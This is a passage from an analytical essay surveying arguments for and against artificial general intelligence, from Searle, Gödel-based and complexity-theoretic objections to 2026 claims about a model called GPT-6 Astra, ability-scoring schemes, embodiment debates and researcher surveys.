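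Searle said the same of a program that simulated every neuron of a Chinese speaker, which is the case that matters for Chalmers's argument. But a real speaker understands Chinese even though none of her neurons does, so a part's lack of understanding can't show that the whole lacks it. Searle also argued that rules about the form of symbols can never produce meaning, but this is the point on which the two sides disagree.

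Some people also share Searle's doubts about felt experience in machines. Chalmers argued against these doubts in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). He imagined replacing a person's neurons one by one with chips that do the same job. Her behaviour would never change, so she would go on reporting vivid colours. If experience depended on living cells, it would have to fade or vanish while she sincerely said that nothing was different. Chalmers finds this implausible, though he hasn't proved it impossible.

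Because Searle grants that the room's answers are perfect, his argument sets no limit on what AI can do. A system that designed a new drug would help the same patients whether or not it understood chemistry.

### Can people see truths that computers can't prove?

Lucas and Penrose tried to find something that people can do but no computer can. They relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about formal systems. A formal system consists of axioms and rules that a computer could use to produce proofs one after another. For any such system *F* that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement *G* that amounts to "*F* cannot prove *G*".

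Suppose *F* is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction. If *F* proved *G*, it could also prove that *G* is provable in *F*, which contradicts *G*. So a consistent *F* cannot prove *G*. Since *G* states that *F* cannot prove it, *G* is true.

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), Lucas argued that a person can follow this reasoning and see that *G* is true, even though *F* cannot prove it, so the person's mind is not *F*. He applied the same argument to any other formal system and concluded that no machine can fully model the mind.

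The main reply is that the person has proved less than Lucas thought. She has proved "if *F* is consistent, then *G* is true", and *F* can prove that too. To conclude that *G* is true, she has to know that *F* is consistent. She might know this about a simple system, but not about a vast one that captured all her mathematical reasoning. Even experts get consistency wrong. Gottlob Frege spent years developing a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in it.

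People also have blind spots like *F*'s. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave an example in 1962, the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas could not say so without contradicting himself.

Lucas objected that people's contradictions are slips, which they correct when they notice them. A computer can also guess, make mistakes and then correct them. Alan Turing had said in a 1947 lecture that a machine expected to be infallible could not also be intelligent.

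Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He proposed that the brain uses a physical process that no computer can simulate. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this process happens in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. Their theory requires quantum states to survive in a warm, wet brain. Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that such states would last less than about 10<sup>−13</sup> seconds, far too short to affect a neuron, which takes about a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff and others disputed his assumptions and calculated longer times, but nobody has shown that the brain contains a process that computers can't simulate.

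The Gödel argument concerns behaviour, specifically which mathematical truths people can establish, although Penrose also uses it to draw conclusions about consciousness. It would apply to any computer-controlled robot, even one with extensive social experience, but Penrose's version does not rule out a machine that used the unknown physics he attributes to the brain. The argument also matters little for everyday mathematics. Mathematicians can in principle write nearly all their proofs in one standard formal system, so AI could match almost everything they publish without going beyond that system.

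### Are minds too complex for mathematics?

Landgrebe and Smith, who are materialists, argue that computers can only run mathematical models and that mathematics can model complex systems only partly. They first made this argument at length in a 2022 book. They define a complex system as one that keeps exchanging energy with its surroundings, changes with its context and history, and has no fixed set of possible states. A human being living among other people is such a system, so they conclude that no program can reproduce human intelligence.

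The formal part of Landgrebe and Smith's argument concerns ergodicity. In an ergodic process, watching one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler's money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a huge crowd of gamblers grows by 5% a round. But a gambler who starts with £100, wins once and loses once has £100 × 1.5 × 0.6 = £90. Over many rounds, nearly everyone loses almost all their money, while a few lucky people raise the average.

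A machine learning model is trained on past examples, and a low error rate on them guarantees good results only if future cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, so no training set can be adequate.

However, success can be possible without being guaranteed. People also learn from a limited past and then have to act in a world that keeps changing. Landgrebe and Smith say that intelligence is the brain's ability to respond well to new situations without preparation. If one physical system has this ability, they need to explain why no artificial one could. They also predict that machines will fail on sequences absent from their training data. GPT-6 Astra's success in unfamiliar games counts against this prediction, unless OpenAI trained it on similar ones.

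Landgrebe and Smith object that an exact emulation would require the starting state of about 10<sup>26</sup> particles in the brain, which nobody could measure. But Chalmers's argument needs only approximately the same behaviour. People keep thinking while the molecules in their brains constantly jostle at random, so the exact state of every particle can hardly be essential. Landgrebe and Smith add that even a perfect simulation of one brain would not predict its changing environment. A living person can't do that either, and an emulation would only have to respond as that person does.

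Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, had already replied to their book. Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, separates two meanings of "cannot": that nobody now knows how to model complex systems fully, and that no method for doing so could ever exist. Solving Turing's halting problem is impossible in the second sense, because one can prove that no program could tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rapaport finds no such proof in the book, which relies partly on the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg having ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics.

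The 2026 essay does not contain one either. Landgrebe and Smith write that they do not think the human mind can create the mathematics required, and they describe the models as unobtainable in practice. These claims are weaker than the mathematical impossibility they claim in their abstract.

Rapaport also objects that AI does not need a complete model. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who says nobody can reach the Moon because no ladder is long enough. A balloonist can fly without tracking every atom of gas, and a self-driving car only has to be safer than human drivers. People also differ in intelligence, so an AI only has to fall within the human range.

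Their argument is about behaviour, and they would also apply it to robots with social lives. They even say that no training data could exist for unconscious practical skills. Video of people's hands and recordings of touch already capture some of these skills, and robots improve when they train on this data. Rapaport suggests going further and raising an AI in human society, as Turing proposed in 1950, but thinks this would need a new theory of learning.

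### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept for the sake of argument that human cognition is a form of computation. They claim to prove that creating human-like AI by learning from data is nevertheless intractable, meaning that the work grows so fast that nobody could finish it in practice.

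Suppose *n* measures the size of a problem. When *n* is 100, a method that takes *n*<sup>3</sup> steps needs a million steps, which a computer doing a billion steps a second finishes in a thousandth of a second. A method that takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps would need about 40 trillion years on the same computer. The theorem concerns NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Quanta Magazine (2023) gives the example of a giant sudoku, which seems much harder to solve than to check. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, but nobody has proved it.

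Van Rooij's team imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect examples of situations and of what people do in them. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than a set limit, that satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B<sub>s</sub>*] ≥ |*B<sub>s</sub>*|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *s* is a situation described in *n* bits, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B<sub>s</sub>* contains the ones people might show in that situation. The fraction is the success rate of choosing at random, and ε(*n*) is a small margin that must not shrink too fast as *n* grows. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and Ingenia might need a success rate of only 1.1%. Her data contain no errors, she may use any learning method, a suitable program is certain to exist, and she doesn't have to succeed on every attempt.

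The proof links her task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1. Either a short, fast program can predict every label, or no short program can do noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the solver must determine which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the puzzle is intractable.

Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. One could give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", then test the resulting program on new strings. After enough repetitions, a program that beat chance would show that the first case holds, and failure would suggest the second. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so the method can't exist.

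van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which may look human but will go wrong in a vast number of situations. Their conclusion is about what people can achieve in practice, since they accept that human-level AI is possible in principle.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof. The strings and labels in Perfect-vs-Chance need not resemble anything people do, so a method might learn human behaviour well but fail to solve the puzzle. There would then be no contradiction.

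He shows the problem by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the labels on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The proof works just as well, so it would show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet a neural network did it in 2012. The same proof would rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Van Rooij's team proved that no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program could generate. Some of those patterns come from cryptography and are designed to look random. Human behaviour is much more regular; a person's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. A learner can have an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others, that suits such regularities. The 2012 network succeeded partly because its structure suited images.

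One could try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour includes the hard patterns, because people can carry out any algorithm, including cryptographic ones. Guerzhoy answers that people have limited memory and usually need pen and paper for long calculations. Learning the patterns may be much easier if the data include these written steps. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret key, nobody could learn the pattern, but failing to guess the key would hardly make an AI less human.

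Van Rooij's partial answer is that the patterns in the proof are not completely arbitrary, because a fast program has to be able to generate them. Guerzhoy replies that this condition still allows a great deal of behaviour that no person would ever produce. Van Rooij and Guest nevertheless cited the theorem again in 2026 when they described AI systems as decoys. Guerzhoy has the better argument about the proof, but he does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable.

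A sound version of the theorem would be about behaviour. It would cover even robots with social lives, because what a robot sees or what a friend tells it can count as a "situation". It would not cover a brain emulation built from scans, which would not have to be learned from examples of behaviour, or a system that reached its goals in its own way, as AlphaGo Zero did when it learned Go without copying human players.

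### Could one machine run far ahead of everyone else?

Chollet, who later co-founded ARC Prize, accepts that people can build very capable machines. In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), he argues against the prediction that a machine slightly better than people at designing AI would design an even better one, and so on, until machines were far more capable than people.

Chollet thinks intelligence depends on a brain working with a body, an environment and a civilisation. A human brain in an octopus's body would probably not do well, and children who grow up without human contact do not develop normal human abilities. Much of what people can do also comes from books, tools and institutions, as the cultural account of human intelligence holds. He argues that a lone machine would face the same limits, so improving its "brain" would not be enough.

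Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, extends this kind of argument to law and economics. He lists 23 requirements for general intelligence and argues that they belong to different levels of description, so that one cannot be restated in terms of another. He infers that no single technical advance can produce AGI. That does not follow, because one advance can satisfy requirements at several levels. In chess, a fork is a move that attacks two pieces at once. Nobody could define a fork in terms of a network's weights, but AlphaZero learned to use forks just by playing against itself.

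Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects machines to overtake people, answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He accepts that a brain needs a suitable environment, but argues that differences between brains still matter enormously, since a chimpanzee raised in a human home does not become a scientist. Chollet had also cited a theorem that no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that the real world contains only some of those problems and is full of regularities that a better mind can exploit. Guerzhoy later made a similar point about human behaviour.

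A modern AI is also not alone in Chollet's sense. It inherits a large part of civilisation through its training text, and it can use tools, order experiments and work with copies of itself. If it had a body and a place in society too, it would have what Chollet says intelligence needs. His argument, which concerns behaviour, limits how fast an AI could pull ahead but does not rule out human-level AI.

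How strict that limit is depends on how much of the work is thinking. If thinking takes up a share *f* of a project's time and AI does it *k* times as fast, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

Suppose AI thinks 100 times as fast as people. If half the time in a drug project is spent waiting for patients to respond, AI will make the project only about twice as fast. If thinking takes up 95% of the time, as it might in mathematics, the work will go about 17 times as fast. Chollet's view could therefore be right for medicine but not for mathematics.

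## Do today's systems already count as general intelligence?

Some people in the AI industry think human-level AI already exists. On 6 September 2026, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the chips OpenAI used to train Astra. According to The Next Web (2026), no other head of such a large company had said so plainly that a particular model is AGI.

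Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more careful in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, held just before the release. He said "we're into the AGI era now" and expected the previous model, Astra or the next one to cross most people's threshold for AGI.

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Brockman told Stratechery that people have their own definitions and that AGI is "almost this blurry thing". Earlier in the year, he had come closer to a standard when he said he was "70 to 80% there". According to R&D World, he expected AI that could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, though with uneven abilities.

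In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman had asked Huang when AI could start a technology company and make it worth $1 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that Huang answered, "I think we've achieved AGI", and added that the company wouldn't have to stay that valuable. He also put the chance of 100,000 such agents building another Nvidia at zero. His September post did not mention the billion-dollar company, and an analyst told Fortune (2026) that the idea remains hypothetical until somebody sees such a company. Building one is a strange standard for general intelligence, because a lucky app could meet it for a month while nearly everyone with ordinary human intelligence would fail.

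Nvidia profits from excitement about AGI. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* reports that Huang's post also called for another 400,000 Nvidia chips, and that he had recently dismissed the term as effectively meaningless. His financial interest doesn't make the claim false, but nobody can check it without a definition of AGI.

Even people who do set a standard can define "competent" AGI so differently that they could agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it qualifies. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, says that "competent AGI" works within a specific domain under close supervision. On Google DeepMind's scale of AGI levels, a "competent" system has to match at least the median skilled adult across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* reports that DeepMind's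 2025 update put AI one level lower, at "emerging".

### Nobody is good at everything

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, makes a more careful case that AGI is here. The four work at the University of California San Diego, in fields ranging from philosophy to computer science. *Nature* published their essay in February 2026, seven months before Astra.

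Their standard is the individual human. Johnson, who described the essay for the university, says they define general intelligence by breadth across areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and by real strength within them. They don't require a machine to always be right or to do every cognitive task, since no person can do either. They also don't require it to think the way a brain does or to surpass people.

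Chen and his co-authors describe three levels of evidence for general intelligence. The first is basic literacy and conversation. In a 2025 study by other researchers at the university, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the actual humans as human. The second level is gold-medal performance in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They think that leading LLMs already meet the first two levels and that few people meet the third.

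This is a good answer to anyone who wants one system to equal the best surgeon, lawyer and plumber, but it is less convincing when AI lacks an ability that nearly everyone has. For example, most adults can remember the next day what a colleague explained to them, while a model with frozen weights can do that only if its software saves a record.

Even so, a person can lose this ability and remain intelligent. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events. Two years later he scored 112 on an intelligence test, where 100 is average. He still had general intelligence by most people's standards, though he could not have managed most jobs. Chen and his co-authors could fairly argue that LLMs also have general intelligence despite lacking this ability. But an employer who wants an AI to replace a member of staff would need more than general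 intelligence in this sense.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects that Chen's group slips from talking about general intelligence to AGI. The difference matters because many people expect AGI to do most human work. The group explicitly leaves profitability out of its definition, so someone could accept its whole argument and learn very little about which jobs AI can do.

### Scoring ten abilities

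*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no question with a score out of 100. It compares a system with the range and skill of a well-educated adult across ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points, and a system that scores 100 is an AGI. The list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing which mental test scores tend to rise and fall together.

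| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a probability problem | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | Work out an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in order | 2 | 4 |
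| Storing long-term memories | Name someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | Say whether two invented words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored zero on storing new memories, its weakest ability. Within memory retrieval, it also got none of the four points for avoiding made-up facts. Its overall speed score was low because it was too slow at tasks involving images, sound or a mouse, although it earned full marks for speed in reading, writing and arithmetic.

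Products such as ChatGPT can make up for a poor memory by keeping long conversations in view or searching stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they take a lot of computation and fail on jobs that depend on weeks of accumulated experience. Brockman, by contrast, told Stratechery that whether memories are in the weights or in a file of notes is a detail, as long as the system learns from its user and adapts. If notes count as memory, GPT-5's memory score of zero reflects the scoring rule more than what a finished product can do. If they don't, a model with frozen weights can never score more than 90, however good it is at everything else.

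The total also depends on how one combines the ten scores. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether a system that scores 90% on speed but retains nothing should get nine points towards general intelligence. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the simple average because strong abilities can hide missing ones.

One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores, written as fractions, and takes the tenth root. A system that scores 50% on everything gets 50% by either method. A system that scores 100% on five abilities and zero on the other five gets 50% from the simple average but zero from the geometric mean. GPT-5 would also get zero, because its memory score is zero. But raising that score to 1 point out of 10 would lift its geometric mean to about 49%, so this method can make a tiny improvement look like a large one. Hendrycks and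 colleagues recommend reporting all ten scores, because a system with a total of 90 out of 100 could still have no lasting memory.

The choice of abilities matters even more. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory abilities from the psychologists' list. They say they wanted to measure a mind and not the quality of its sensors and limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory but gives sensing and movement half the weight:

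*G* = 0.5 × (average cognitive score) + 0.5 × (sensorimotor score)

A system with perfect reasoning but no ability to sense or move would score 50% on this scale. On the scale used by Hendrycks and colleagues, it would lose no points for being unable to move or touch anything.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that fixing the list of abilities in advance stops anyone from dropping an awkward one after seeing how a model performs, unless they openly revise the definition. But it adds that the scale tests whether a system covers many areas, not whether it can apply its skills in new conditions.

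In August 2026, the project's website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-6 Astra would presumably do better at working out unstated rules, since it learned ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games efficiently. Anyone can grade GPT-6 Astra with the published tasks, but graders who disagree about notes could give scores up to 10 points apart for that reason alone.

### Is it enough to solve problems on paper?

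AGI originally included physical work. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes the early idea as a computer that could do anything a person could, such as making coffee or fixing a car. Most of the field moved to narrower definitions as robotics fell behind. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* reports that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, predicted in 1970 that machines would soon be able to both read Shakespeare and grease a car. Under a later proposal, often credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine would have to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.

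Astra looks like a strong candidate for general intelligence if that only requires solving problems a person could solve on paper, such as proving a theorem, drafting a contract or planning a journey. LeCun would not accept that test. He has often pointed out that a ten-year-old can clear a table and load the dishwasher without special training, and that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Mathematical ability, however strong, is not evidence against his objection, and the results of robots that fail about half their trials in unfamiliar homes support it.

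The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell rejects the division between thinking and moving. Her argument counts against one possible reply to LeCun, that AI has matched people at thinking but not yet at moving. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she lists the belief that intelligence is all in the brain among four fallacies of AI research. She cites evidence that people's thinking is bound up with perception, action and emotion. If so, developers can't finish the cognitive part of intelligence first and add the physical part later.

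Mitchell's view suggests that a system without a body should also have trouble with some problems on paper, and GPT-5 did. Hendrycks and colleagues gave it no points for visual reasoning, which includes mentally rotating shapes and judging which folded pattern makes a cube. People may solve these problems by drawing on years of handling objects. But GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics, so a lot of difficult thinking evidently doesn't require a body. Mitchell's argument is therefore stronger for spatial and practical problems than for thought in general.

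Chen and his co-authors answer the objection that intelligence requires a body with the example of Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and was no less intelligent for it. However, Hawking was 21 when doctors diagnosed his illness. He had already spent two decades walking and handling objects, and he could still see and hear afterwards. His case shows that intelligence can survive the loss of movement, but it leaves open whether intelligence would develop in something that had never had a body.

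### The same results, read two ways

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems with definite answers. When Epoch AI introduced it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 97.6% for Astra. Between those dates, Epoch corrected faulty problems and dropped some, so the two tests weren't identical, but the corrections can't explain most of the rise.

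People who think AGI has arrived say that whenever machines do something sceptics said they couldn't, the sceptics name something else. On this view, a system that keeps passing tests in mathematics, programming and unfamiliar games has the general ability those tests were meant to detect.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus see the speed as a reason for suspicion. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they reply to Chen and his co-authors that such claims confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with real-world flexibility. Similarly, a student who has practised on hundreds of past papers may do very well in the exam but struggle in her first job.

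New benchmarks don't easily settle whether today's systems count as general intelligence. Models often start near zero on them, but this would be expected even if their earlier success did carry over, because designers pick tasks that current models fail. A test that every model passed would be useless for measuring progress. A set of tasks chosen without checking what AI can do would be much better evidence.

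Unsolved problems are a better test of general intelligence, since developers can't train a model on the answers. But Astra solved two of 68 open Erdős problems, a result that people who think today's systems already qualify can count as a triumph and skeptics can count as 66 failures.

Failures on easy tasks cause a similar disagreement. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, calls them "deeply flawed imitators". R&D World quotes his examples, from an October 2025 talk, of models that mislabelled the parts of an elephant and drew five hands when asked for three. Those examples are old, but some unreliability has persisted in newer models. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* describes a 2026 OpenAI model that led several rankings but had difficulty recognizing the limits of its knowledge.

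Chen and his co-authors reply that people have false memories and biases too, and nobody concludes that they lack intelligence. That is true, but people's mistakes are easier to predict. Someone who can do calculus can almost certainly count hands, whereas an LLM's success at a hard task is weaker evidence that it will succeed at an easy one. Even if Marcus's examples don't show that AI lacks intelligence, they matter to anyone who wants to use it without supervision.

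Emily Bender objects that an LLM trained only on text has learned the form of language without its meaning. She and her co-authors called such systems "stochastic parrots" in 2021. According to Johnson, Chen's group takes this criticism to imply that LLMs must fail on truly new problems. New mathematical proofs by LLMs are strong evidence against that prediction. The proofs don't bear on Bender's claim about meaning, but that claim can't be used to predict what an LLM will fail to do.

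Astra's results decide little on their own, since both Marcus and Brockman can cite them as evidence for their views. In a post quoted in gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that Astra looked "pretty impressive" and that reports suggested a genuine advance. He saw this as support for his long-held argument that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, because Astra had built such models during some of its best work. Brockman had said in the spring, according to Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that text models were going to reach AGI.

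The AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades, including Turing's imitation game, Wozniak's coffee test, and a test of whether a machine could hold ordinary jobs. For the imitation game and the Lovelace test, which asks a machine to create something its designers can't account for, the society had evidence only from earlier GPT models. It also warned against adding up the achievements of different systems. For example, OpenAI announced a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations in the same month, but says a more capable internal model produced it and Astra only helped check it.

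The comparison also includes ten tasks from Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. They agreed that completing eight would be strong evidence of generality. Many people can do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film. Others include writing an Oscar-quality screenplay and making a Nobel-quality discovery. Hardly anyone could do eight of the ten, so a system could fail this test and still pass the one set by Chen and his co-authors.

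Astra's other scores don't clearly support either side. OpenAI reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests operating a computer, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work through typed commands. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures one specific part of AGI and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it.

### What researchers expect

Surveys of researchers asked about different things, so their results seem to contradict one another. The 2025 survey below comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, and had 475 respondents. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of experts who make regular predictions about AI.

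| Survey | Date | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | Published March 2025 | Will scaling up current approaches produce AGI? | 76% said unlikely or very unlikely |
| AI Impacts | Late 2023 | When will unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 50% chance by 2047 |
| AI Impacts | Late 2023 | When will machines be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply? | 50% chance by 2116 |
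| Forecasting Research Institute | April and May 2026 | When will most of the panel agree that AGI exists? | 80% chance before 2100; if so, a median of 2050 |

The AAAI question was about one method, scaling up current approaches. A researcher could expect AGI within ten years and still answer "unlikely" because she thinks it will take a new idea. It is also unclear what that method includes. Astra combines text prediction with reinforcement learning, tools and notes, and respondents may have disagreed about how much of that was "current" in 2025.

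AI Impacts found that wording alone can change AI researchers' forecasts. Machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation too, yet the median date they gave was 69 years later for occupations than for tasks. Perhaps people think of writing and calculation when asked about tasks, but of nurses and electricians when asked about occupations. Either date is a poor guide to what AI researchers firmly believe.

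Under the Forecasting Research Institute's demanding definition, an AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a median date of 2050, which implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, gave a median of 2047, also assuming AGI arrives this century.

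All of these people answered before Astra came out. The institute's panel answered in the spring, when no published score on ARC-AGI-3 had reached 1%, so some members may now expect AGI sooner. But many would have no reason to change their answer about whether today's systems already count as general intelligence. Matching one ordinary person is much easier than outperforming a leading professional in every office job, so a panel member could agree with Chen and his co-authors that LLMs already have general intelligence and still not expect what the institute calls AGI until 2050.
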